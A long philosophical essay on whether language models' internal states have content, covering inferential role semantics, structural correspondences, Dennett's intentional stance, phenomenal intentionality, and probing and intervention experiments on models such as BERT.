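It is hard to say which inferences determine a concept's meaning. If only inferences that hold by definition count, such as from "cat" to "animal", then "cat" and "dog" have the same role. If all inferences count, the meaning of each word depends on its connections with every other word, a view called meaning holism. On this view, if a cat owner learns that cats can't taste sugar, she then means something slightly different by "cat" and "sugar", and she no longer shares either concept with her sister, who hasn't heard. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that no workable psychology could be built on such meanings.

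Block answers by replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. If one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't, their concepts of a tiger are still similar enough for them to disagree about tigers. This fits how people ordinarily talk about shared ideas. But it requires a way to measure similarity. Because a concept's role consists of its links to other concepts, comparing two people's concepts of a tiger also means comparing their concepts of stripes and danger.

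Fodor and Lepore also objected that the meaning of a phrase should depend on the meanings of its words, but its inferential role may not. Someone may infer that a rattling snake is dangerous without inferring this from "rattling" or "snake" alone. Block replied that the inference may not be part of the phrase's meaning. If it is, he argued, it can also be part of the role of "snake", which includes the inferences the word supports in combination with "rattling".

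Mistakes are a greater difficulty. In an example that Block takes from Kripke, someone says that 57 + 65 = 5. She may mean addition and have made a mistake, or she may be correctly using a different operation that gives 5 for these two numbers but otherwise matches addition. Her actual inferences could be the same in both cases. A defender can define the role by the inferences she would make if she made no mistakes, but then needs some other way to identify a mistake.

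### From roles to truth

"Ollie lives near Bergen" is true if Ollie, a cat, lives near Bergen. The sentence's inferential role includes the step to "Ollie lives in Norway", and from there to other sentences, but these steps only connect sentences to one another, not to the cat. Fodor compared the theory to a claim that "Napoleon won at Waterloo" means a set of instructions for finding that sentence in the New York Public Library, which would lead a reader to more words and not to Napoleon.

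Putnam's best-known example shows that inferential roles inside the head can't determine reference. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is another chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Someone there who knows no chemistry draws the same inferences with "water" as her double on Earth, but her word refers to XYZ.

Block accepts this and divides meaning into two factors, a symbol's role inside the head and its connection to the world, perhaps through a causal chain. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" differ only in the first factor, because both names refer to the same person. "Water" on the two planets differs only in the second. Gilbert Harman instead extended the role into the world to include seeing and handling water. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that even an inferential theory must tie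 language to some interaction with the world, as when someone sees a cat and says "This is a cat".

None of these versions derives truth from inference alone. Fodor and Lepore asked what would then make Block's two factors, inferential role and truth conditions, match. They saw nothing to stop a sentence from having the inferential role of "Water is greenish" but being true only if 3 is a prime number. Block replied that anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not these are parts of meaning. His reply is fair, but it doesn't answer the question.

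### Roles learned from text

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that language models have already acquired part of what their words mean. Their main example is a postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or larger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Nobody has considered all these in advance, but people recognise each as a stamp because they know that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have it delivered. A model that has learned these connections has learned a good part of the concept. It can learn them from text because the people who wrote the text used the concept, much as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the moon's movements.

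On this view, reference is one optional part of a concept's role. Piantadosi and Hill say that Bender and Koller's octopus lacks some of what belongs to *coconut*, just as people who had never heard of H₂O lacked some of what now belongs to *water*. The stamp example is persuasive because a stamp is whatever does a certain job, but "cat" would still refer to the same animals even if most of what people believe about them turned out to be false. Reference, the part of the concept that a model may lack, is therefore what makes the concept about cats.

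It is also unclear whether a model draws inferences at all. Millière and Buckner point out that the correlations a model learns by predicting text may only imitate the roles that matter for meaning. A model completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", for instance, because the words usually go together, not because it has drawn a conclusion. Block's roles also include links to perception and behaviour, and a text model neither perceives nor behaves in the ordinary sense.

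Nicholas Shea's distinction between two kinds of computation makes this objection more precise. Some steps depend on the particular contents involved, like going from "Curiosity killed the" to "cat". Others follow a rule that works for any content, like inferring q from "if p then q" and p. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to trace chains of variables in short programs, such as finding that c is 7 when a = 7, b = a and c = b. The network began with shallow shortcuts but ended with a general procedure that worked whichever variables appeared, so a network can learn to follow a rule from statistics.

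It is less clear whether ordinary language models do so consistently. They seem to have a general mechanism for syllogisms, but what they have learned about the world can override it when a valid conclusion is unbelievable. People make similar errors, and are more likely to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion. People still make inferences despite these errors, so the errors alone don't show that a system can't.

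*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 survey, conducted before these experiments, in which about half of researchers on language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also reports Ellie Pavlick's view that thought experiments won't settle the matter, and that researchers should check whether a model's states have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

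### Three states, three towns and three notes

A structural correspondence is a mapping that preserves relations. If f assigns a thing to each internal state, then for any two states a and b,

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)),

where R is a relation between states and S is a relation between things. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, gives the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. Draw a dot for each person and a line between any two who are acquainted. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although a line is nothing like an acquaintance.

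Suppose a delivery robot has three internal states at positions 1, 2 and 3 along a line, and three towns lie 100, 200 and 300 km along a road. Matching the states to the towns in order preserves the distances, on a scale of 100 km to one unit. But matching them to the notes C, D and E works equally well, on a scale of two semitones to one unit:

| States | Distance between states | Distance between towns | Interval between notes |
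|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 100 km | 2 semitones |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 100 km | 2 semitones |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 200 km | 4 semitones |

Matching the states to the towns in reverse order also preserves every distance in the table. So the structure doesn't determine whether the states concern towns or notes, or even which state goes with which town.

Newman's objection goes further. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the world outside our experience. Newman replied that any collection of things can have any structure, provided it has enough members. For example, we can define a relation that holds between Ollie and a teaspoon, and between the teaspoon and the Eiffel Tower, but not between Ollie and the tower. These three things then have the same structure as the robot's states, where only neighbours are one unit apart. If any relation counts, a claim about the world's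 structure is only a claim about how many things it contains.

Newman allowed that a claim about structure is informative if it names a definite relation, such as distance by road. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations or other fit our theory, which tells us only how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations that actually hold between things, which tells us a great deal. A theory of content can therefore exclude the relation invented for Ollie and the teaspoon. But distance and pitch are both ordinary relations, so excluding invented ones doesn't settle whether the towns or the notes are represented.

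How the robot uses its states can settle whether they represent the towns or the notes. Suppose the robot subtracts one position from another to decide how much fuel to carry. If a fault moves the second state from 2 to 1.5, the robot will carry fuel for only 50 km on the trip from the first town to the second and stop halfway. The fault makes no difference to anyone playing the notes. The robot's success depends on how well its states match the towns. Causal contact could also settle the question, for example if a sensor switched on the first state whenever the robot entered the first town.

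Rats may have something similar. Each place cell in the hippocampus is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes theories of route planning on which the rat's brain runs through this network to find a short path to the goal while the rat stands still. If these theories are right, the connections between cells help the rat because they match the layout of the maze.

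### Colours, places and dates

Two early studies found evidence that models trained on text contain such maps. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA prompts containing names of colours and compared the models' activations with a standard system of coordinates in which similar colours lie close together. The match was modest but statistically significant, so words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on the activations of existing models, including Llama 2, and recovered the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of events.

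In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that two models arranged the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Changing where a day or month fell on the circle changed the model's answer to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. This was better evidence than a probe alone, because it showed that the arrangement affected the answers.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), by Dhruva Karkada and colleagues, helps explain where the maps come from. It shows that how often two months appear together in text depends on how far apart they are in the year, and proves that this pattern is enough to arrange the months in a circle in simple models of word meaning. The circle could survive even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. That makes sense if the use of many other words,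 such as "snow", also varies with the time of year.

The calendar shaped the text, and the text shaped the model, so the model's states match both. The same is probably true of colours and cities. We should therefore expect a match with the world even if the model uses its states only to keep track of words.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that image models and text models are approaching a single structure because both learn about the same reality. Some of the apparent agreement between models was spurious, but other evidence points to shared structure. Piantadosi and Hill cite work from 2017 that matched the word vectors of different languages well enough to translate between them without a dictionary. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of one text model into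 those of another without any examples of the same text encoded by both.

Three evenly spaced points match many things, including both the towns and the notes, but thousands of words with their own pattern of distances match very few. A rich structure can therefore narrow down what a set of states might be about, as long as the theory excludes relations invented for the purpose. It is weaker evidence that the states are about the world. Text models may share a structure because they learned from similar human writing, and sharing it doesn't show that they use it.

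### Does the match do any work?

Williams asks whether a model that handles only text could exploit a match with the world. For this, he says, the relations among the model's states must affect what it does next, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the world. He illustrates the first condition with an example from Shea. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and their colours might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour.

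For the first condition, Williams relies on an experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. They found that a model produced "Warsaw" from "Poland" partly by adding a certain vector to its activations. Adding the same vector when the model would otherwise have named China made it output "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and the experiment doesn't quite show that the model compares the positions of countries and capitals. But it suggests that some directions between points affect the output, unlike the colours of neurons.

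The second condition depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that keeps answering "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland but still right about what people are likely to write. Williams thinks pretraining alone makes likely text the standard, while fine-tuning on people's ratings can make truth the standard, as Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue.

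Even a model that only predicts text might use a map of the world to do so, and Williams proposes a way to find out. Researchers could adjust the model's states to match either the facts or the statistics of text more closely, and see which change helps more. They would need cases in which the two differ, such as if "Australia" appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital.

In the closest existing experiment, from 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two older models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Pushing the activations for a city away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while pushing them towards the coordinates helped only a little. Williams notes that nobody had fine-tuned these models on people's ratings, so the researchers should have scored the answers on how probable they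 were, not on whether they were true. The researchers also didn't test the rival explanation that the models were using a map of which words occur together.

Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the world in this way, but that nobody has yet shown they do. His argument supports this modest conclusion well. It also shows that structure is not enough by itself, since he relies on a model's training to determine what counts as success, much as a functional theory does. His account therefore also faces the problem of raters who approve of confident falsehoods. Structure can make the content of a state more specific. Selection for accurate answers about geography might explain why a group of states concerns places at all, and the relations among the states could explain why one of them concerns Warsaw.

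### One item on its own

On this theory, a stored item represents nothing until it is connected to the rest. Newman remarked that a set of dots with no lines between them has no structure. Suppose an engineer adds a fourth state to the delivery robot but gives it no position on the line. The robot can store and retrieve the state, but nothing makes it about a fourth town rather than a fourth note. If she places it at position 4, where the robot's fuel calculations can use it, the state represents a place 400 km along the road, even though the robot has never been there.

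The photograph on the laptop has more structure than an isolated dot, because neighbouring pixels show neighbouring parts of Ollie. Ollie's owner uses this correspondence between the file and the cat when she looks at the picture to see whether his bib reaches his chin. The laptop doesn't use it, since it would display any other picture just as well. The laptop also makes no inferences from the file, about Ollie or anything else.

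A sentence in a database can be just as isolated. If the database returns "Ollie lives near Bergen" but cannot answer which country he lives in, the sentence has almost no inferential role there. For the model trained on sentences about the lighthouse, the new fact's role depends on what the training changed. If the training only made the model likely to produce those words, the fact is nearly as isolated as it was in the database. If the model also infers that Ollie lives in Norway and would have a long journey to Rome, the fact has an inferential role, and experiments can test for such connections. On the holistic version of the theory, the model's concept of a lighthouse has then changed slightly too, because it is now linked to the fact that a cat lives in one.

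Researchers find the concept vector for *cat* among the model's own activations, so it is related to other vectors before anyone injects it. It is probably closer to the vector for *dog* than to the one for *invoice*. But these relations matter only if the model uses them. If injecting the vector only makes the model more likely to write the word "cat", it has triggered the word without the rest of the concept.

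## Interpretation and consciousness as sources of content

Proponents of functional and structural theories start with an internal state and look for what makes it about something. Interpretationists start with a system's behaviour as a whole and hold that the system has beliefs about cats if attributing such beliefs to it best explains that behaviour. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality start with conscious experience and hold that all content ultimately comes from it.

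### The intentional stance

Suppose Ollie's owner plays chess against her laptop and wants to predict its next move. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways she could try. From the physical stance, she would calculate what the currents in the chips will do, which would take far longer than the game. From the design stance, she would assume that the program works as designed and go through its instructions. People use this stance when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, she would treat the program as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are. A typical position allows about thirty legal moves, but only half a dozen or so have any merit. If the program would lose a rook by taking her knight, she can predict that it won't take it.

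An interpreter who takes the intentional stance attributes to a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have. These beliefs are mostly truths that the system has had a chance to learn and that matter to its goals. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the system had reason to trust.

Dennett thinks that if the intentional stance predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and in detail, that thing is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like. Many people use it that way, but Dennett's 1981 claim was stronger.

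Dennett's claim doesn't make everything a believer. A lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is, but he excludes it because we already knew it would do nothing and invented the desire to fit. He does include thermostats, as the simplest case. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought this went too far. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he proposes that we speak of beliefs only when doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. When Ollie hears someone open a tin, he may run downstairs, scratch at the kitchen door or cry at his owner, and the belief that there is food in the kitchen helps explain all of these. A thermostat does the same thing by the same mechanism every time, so describing the mechanism is enough.

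On Dennett's view, we find out that the stance works for a system before we decide which of its internal states are representations. A state counts as one only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of such a system. Some beliefs may not correspond to any separate state. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This predicted its play well, but no instruction mentioned bringing the queen out early. The tendency came from many other instructions working together.

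### Patterns that a physicist would miss

Dennett argues that even if having beliefs is a matter of being predictable in a certain way, the pattern that makes the predictions possible exists whether or not anyone notices it. He imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement on Earth without attributing a belief to anyone. A woman answers her telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and asks him to buy wine on the way. A human eavesdropper predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating a vast number of physical events, including every time the car brakes. The Martian would also miss the pattern, because it would not see that the husband could have taken another road or gone to another shop and still arrived with wine.

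Dennett, in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs with centres of gravity. Nobody can touch a ship's centre of gravity, but ignoring it when loading cargo may sink the ship. He contrasts this with the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but explains nothing.

He also says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of it. For example, listing 1,000 binary digits takes 1,000 bits. If the digits alternate between 0 and 1 except in ten places, the rule and its exceptions take only a little over 100 bits, because ten bits are enough to pick out any one place. Attributing beliefs to someone similarly gives a short description of much of her behaviour, with exceptions for when she is tired or forgetful.

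### Two interpretations that fit equally well

In 1973, Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs and the meanings of his words without knowing any of them in advance, a problem he called radical interpretation. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour, while David Lewis, in a 1974 reply, allowed the interpreter every physical fact about the stranger. Nobody has such complete knowledge of a person, but engineers can record all of a language model's weights and activations. Chalmers therefore proposes a third version of the problem, which starts from these and from relevant facts about the model's surroundings.

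More than one interpretation may fit the same facts. The chess program might want to win and believe that giving checkmate wins the game, or it might want to lose and believe that giving checkmate loses it. Both interpretations predict the same moves. Interpretationists exclude the second by appealing to a principle of charity, under which an interpreter should prefer to attribute beliefs that are reasonable and mostly true. This is fair here, since a program built around the rules of chess has had ample opportunity to "learn" who wins.

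Charity helps less with an example W. V. Quine published in 1960. A speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit parts*, and since these are always found together, either translation makes what he says true. Lewis later suggested that some contents are better candidates than others because they are more natural. Rabbits do seem a more natural thing to talk about than their undetached parts, but this preference doesn't come from the speaker's behaviour.

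Dennett accepts that such ties are possible, as he did with the tribe's word "glug", but he expects them to matter little in practice, at least for people. A thermostat's control unit could regulate the amount of water in a tank just as well as the heat in a room, so its states are hardly about temperature. If engineers gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it would fit fewer and fewer other uses. Dennett credits John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, with a comparison to code-breaking. Three letters of cipher could stand for "cat" or "dog", but a whole page will almost certainly make sense in only one way. This is a good answer to the problem of unrelated interpretations, but it does not help with rabbits and their parts, which occur together, so hearing more from the speaker would not separate the two interpretations. Chalmers notes that theories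 based on how a system uses its states often leave such questions open, so many philosophers now also appeal to the information the states carry.

### Does it matter how the behaviour comes about?

If behaviour alone determines what a system believes, Block's lookup table has beliefs about cats. Dennett can reply that no real system could store a response for every situation, so the brain must use compact, flexible representations. Sensible behaviour across many situations would then be good evidence of such representations. But this doesn't answer Block, because his argument doesn't depend on whether anyone could build the table.

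Lewis has a better reply, because his interpreter can look inside Karl and see whether anything there links one belief with another. An interpretationist who takes this option has to say which internal processes qualify, and will probably need something like inferential roles to do so. Davidson also looked beyond present behaviour, since he denied that Swampman's conversation was enough to give him thoughts.

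### Language models as believers

Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationism requires neither consciousness nor any particular internal structure. For an interpretationist, a model's apparent ability to coin a name and use it consistently is therefore direct evidence that it has beliefs and intentions. They call for careful study of many kinds of behaviour and of what best explains them, because they don't think one ability is enough.

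It is unclear which behaviour belongs to the model. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, observes that a bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. He thinks belief is closely connected to behaviour, so the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as the system becomes more capable. A robot that can go and see whether Ollie is on the windowsill is a better candidate for having beliefs than a program that can only continue a sentence about him.

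*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's criterion and finds it harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. A small change of context can change what a model seems to believe, and models often treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Suppose a user writes in the style of a medieval astronomer and the model replies that the Sun goes round the Earth. The model may have a false belief, or it may be playing a character. After a play, we can ask an actor whether she believes her lines. We can also question the model in a new conversation, but the new context may give it another part to play.

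One way to make belief attributions more consistent is to attribute the belief to something smaller than the model. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we are talking to a virtual entity bound to the memory of a particular conversation. On this view, the astronomer could have one belief in one conversation while the same weights support a different belief in another, but each believer would be very short-lived.

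Chalmers calls such entities quasi-agents and their states quasi-beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way interpretationists define belief, but does not offer the definition as an account of what beliefs are. Congdon's example is the AI model Claude, which seemed to "quasi-desire" to send appreciative e-mails to famous computer scientists. The term is useful for predicting what a chatbot will do, but leaves open whether the chatbot has real beliefs.

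DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, thinks interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a reason for caution that applies even if a model's states do represent the world. A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France may not *believe* that it is Paris, because a belief is defective if it is false, and the model's state may not be defective in that way. An interpretationist could look for signs that falsehood matters to the system's behavior, such as whether it abandons a claim when given good evidence against it. A single retraction would be weak evidence, since a model may also give way to a user who merely insists.

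### Content from experience

When Ollie's owner looks up and sees him on the windowsill, it seems to her that there is something grey and furry a few metres away. Nobody has to interpret her experience to give it this content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), some defenders of phenomenal intentionality, including Angela Mendelovici, hold that experience provides the only content there is. Most hold the more moderate view that all other content depends at least partly on it. The case against machines without experience can be put as follows:

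1. Experience presents things as being some way, without an interpreter.
2. Nothing else, except a suitable link to experience, gives a state one definite content.
3. A state has content of its own only if that content is definite.
4. So a state with no link to experience has no content of its own.

The conclusion follows from the second and third premises. The first is meant to show that experience can be a source of content.

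Charles Siewert supports the first premise by arguing that when something looks X-shaped to someone, the way things look to her is accurate if there is an X-shaped thing in front of her and inaccurate otherwise. Terence Horgan and John Tienson add that someone who sees a red pen on a table sees the red as belonging to an object at a certain place in a room. They also think that conscious thoughts have their own feel, and that two creatures with exactly the same experiences throughout their lives would therefore share many beliefs. On this view, Swampman can have thoughts as soon as he has experiences, which many people will find more believable than Davidson's verdict.

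The premise is convincing for sight but harder to apply to a general feeling of gloom. Brie Gertler objects that the dependence could run the other way, with content giving rise to experience. Experience also doesn't fully determine what a thought is about. If Ollie's twin were on the windowsill, the owner's experience could be exactly the same, but it would be of the twin. Brian Loar, who defended phenomenal intentionality, accepted this kind of point. He thought experience gives a thought its sense of being directed at something, while relations outside the thinker help determine what it refers to. So even on his theory, a conscious thought needs some connection with Ollie to be about him.

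The second premise relies on cases such as Quine's rabbit. If neither behaviour nor the brain's wiring makes a thought about rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts, perhaps the way the thought feels does. This requires thinking of rabbits to feel different from thinking of undetached rabbit parts, apart from any words or pictures that come to mind. Many philosophers can't find any such difference, and it is even harder to find in arithmetic. Meaning addition would have to feel different from meaning an operation that gives other answers only for numbers too large for anyone to have considered.

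The premise also leads to a kind of dualism that many of its supporters would like to avoid. If all the physical facts about a person leave open what she is thinking, and her experience settles it, then the physical facts can't settle her experience either. Adam Pautz defends a form of phenomenal intentionality but objects to the argument partly for this reason.

The third premise seems to me the least secure of the three.

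A frog's detector may represent something in front of the tongue even if there is no exact answer about whether it represents that thing as food or as a small dark object. It could still be wrong when nothing is there. If content can be partly indefinite, a machine's states could have some content even if some questions about that content have no answer.

### Content without awareness

Even when the owner is fast asleep, she believes that Ollie lives near Bergen. Searle allowed for this with his connection principle, on which an unconscious state has content only if it is a disposition to produce conscious states. We always represent a thing in some particular way, for example as Hesperus and not as Phosphorus. Searle thought that no fact about unconscious neurons could determine which way, and concluded that an unconscious belief must get its way of representing a thing from the conscious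 thoughts it can produce.

Mendelovici goes further and denies that dormant beliefs have any content, so on her view the sleeping owner represents nothing about where the cat lives. Searle's position is easier to accept, but it depends on what it means for a state to be able to become conscious. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that no reading of this condition is both plausible and strict enough to exclude the unconscious states that cognitive scientists rely on.

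In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex and said he could see nothing in part of his visual field. When they made him guess, he could point to lights there and often tell an X from an O. This ability, called blindsight, suggests that a state can represent a light's position without any experience of it. The evidence is not conclusive, because D.B. sometimes reported a vague feeling that something was there, and Ian Phillips has argued that blindsight is very poor conscious vision.

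Ordinary vision gives a clearer example. The brain compares the different images in the two eyes to estimate distance, and nobody is aware of the comparison. In a 3-D film, the two images of a shark can differ as they would if it were a metre away, so the process produces the wrong distance. Vision scientists explain what the viewer sees by saying that her visual system has misrepresented the distance. Searle would say that the early stages are only neurophysiology, which we describe *as if* it had content. This view is consistent, but it implies that the error begins only with the experience, even though the process that produced the experience had already gone wrong.

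According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Davies suggests a compromise in which Searle may be right about one kind of intentionality, while cognitive science uses another kind that doesn't depend on consciousness. If so, a machine without experience might lack thoughts like ours but still have states that are correct or incorrect about cats.

Uriah Kriegel combines the two theories. He holds that an unconscious state has content if an ideal rational interpreter, who has experiences, would interpret it as having that content. It isn't clear why this couldn't apply to a language model too, although the content of the model's states would then derive from a possible interpreter's experience.

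### The hieroglyph copier

Even if a machine were conscious, it might not understand its own words. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. She is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, and an Egyptologist could read the result, but the signs mean nothing to her. Her actions are directed towards a goal, but Krzanowski distinguishes this from semantic intentionality, which requires states that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself. He concludes that consciousness and goals together aren't enough for semantic intentionality.

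The example shows that a conscious system need not understand the symbols it produces. Searle's room already showed this, since the man inside is conscious throughout. But the example doesn't show that consciousness gives the copier no content. She sees an owl-shaped sign to the left of a wavy line, and she can be wrong about that. Horgan and Tienson could say that she experiences the signs' shapes but lacks the experience of understanding what they mean. To refute phenomenal intentionality, Krzanowski would need an example of someone who has every experience that goes with understanding a sentence and still doesn't understand it.

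His conclusion still matters for language models, because any experience a model had while writing about Ollie might concern tokens, or something we have no word for, and have nothing to do with cats. Evidence that a model was conscious would therefore not be evidence that it understood its answers. Krzanowski allows that the right functional organisation might produce states with a standard of correctness, but he thinks current models lack it because their training rewards likely text. Supporters of functional theories would reply that training on accurate answers can supply such a standard.

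### A fact that a model repeats

Suppose the model trained on sentences about Ollie's lighthouse answers "near Bergen" every time someone asks where he lives. An interpretationist would ask what else it does. If it also suggests a vet in Bergen, predicts that Ollie sees plenty of rain and corrects a user who places him in Rome, attributing to it the belief that he lives near Bergen explains all these responses. If it only repeats the sentence, saying that it has this belief adds almost nothing to saying that it has learned a reply. Researchers have developed measures of how deeply a model believes an inserted fact, which test whether the model uses the fact beyond repeating it.

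By the same standard, the laptop has no belief about Ollie, because anyone can predict what it will do with his photograph from the design stance alone. The same goes for the four-unit network. An injected concept vector might make a model name a cat, but one word is very little behaviour to interpret.

A defender of phenomenal intentionality would say that neither the repeated answer nor the vet in Bergen is enough to show that the model's state has content of its own. The state would have to be an experience or have the right link to one. On this view, it wouldn't matter that researchers had put the state there. When surgeons stimulate a patient's visual cortex, her experience may present a flash of light at a certain place even though there isn't one. An injected state could misrepresent in the same way if the model experienced it, but the model's answers can't settle whether it experiences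 anything.

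## Reading and altering a network's internal states

To apply a functional or structural theory to a language model, someone has to find the internal states that the theory is about. Besides recording a model's activations, researchers can change any of them while it runs. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for deciding whether a pattern of activations represents a feature of the input:

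- **Information:** the activations carry information about the feature.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the feature.

Harding takes these from existing philosophical work and does not offer them as a new theory of content. Supporters of rival theories can adopt them and add their own account of what makes a state wrong.

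Much of the early work concerned grammar. In "The cat near the boats ___ asleep", a model should give "is" a higher probability than "are", even though the nearest noun is plural. It therefore needs some way to track whether the subject is singular or plural.

### A probe, step by step

Suppose researchers suspect that one layer of a model tracks whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They collect a few thousand sentences, half of each kind, and label them. They run the model on these sentences and record the layer's activations at the subject. Then they train a probe on most of the recordings and test it on the rest. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

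A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. BERT, a model from 2018 that fills in missing words, has 768 activations per token in each layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations for "cats" are h = (2, 1) and training has given the probe the weights b = (0.6, 0.8). The score is then

λ = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

If positive scores mean plural and negative ones singular, the probe has classified "cats" correctly.

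Success on new sentences shows that the activations carry information about number, and it also gives a minimum amount. Let Z be the subject's number and H(Z) the uncertainty about it in bits. Let L be the probe's average loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. Apart from sampling error,

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

When half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.2 bits means the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about grammatical number.

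But the probe may have learned the answers itself. The activations for "cats" also identify the word, so a powerful probe could memorise a list of plural nouns even if the model did nothing to group them together. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. In a control task for nouns, researchers toss a coin to label each noun A or B, and keep that label wherever the noun appears. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. If a large probe scores 97% on grammatical number and 94% on the coin-toss labels, its success on number is little evidence of how the model organises its activations. A linear probe that scores 96% and 58% would be much better evidence.

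Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), if representing something only requires carrying information about it, language models face no special barrier to representing the world. That is true, but the same theory would also allow a laptop to represent the cats in its picture files.

A probe can also detect a different feature from the one its makers intended. In a study described by Millière and Buckner, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined probes that researchers had trained to separate true statements from false ones. When tested on negations of the same statements, the probes did worse than chance. They had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training examples, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

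### Erasing and reversing the pattern

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did this with BERT. For a single direction b of length 1, their method replaces h with

h̃ = h − αλb.

In the example with two activations, α = 1 gives (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score is then 0, so the change has erased what the probe could read. With α = 2, the result is (−0.4, −2.2) and the score is −2, so the probe now classifies "cats" as singular. Neither change affects the part of h at right angles to b, which may carry other information.

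If the model relies on this direction, erasing it should reduce the model's accuracy in selecting "is" or "are" to chance, and reversing it should make the model produce the wrong verb nearly every time. Reversal is the stronger test, because many kinds of damage could reduce accuracy to chance.

Hao and Linzen looked for several directions by training a probe, erasing what it had found and training another on what was left. The unaltered BERT preferred the right verb 91.7% of the time in sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". When they pushed every word's layer 8 activations to the opposite side along eight directions, BERT preferred the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. Earlier experiments of this kind had mostly produced small effects.

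Changing only the subject's activations at that layer had a much weaker effect, because other words can also show the subject's number. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" shows that the author is singular, and changing the activations for "author" alone had no effect. In sentences without such a clue, changing only the subject's activations in the lower layers brought accuracy close to zero. So the network can encode the subject's number at one word or across several.

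An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. If it scrambles the model's information about which noun goes with which verb, the model will make mistakes even if it never used the information about grammatical number. Harding therefore requires that the intervention leave other information roughly intact and worsen the output in the expected way. If erasing number changes the probabilities from 99% "is" and 1% "are" to 50% each, that is evidence that the model used the information. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be, because the likely verb is still singular.

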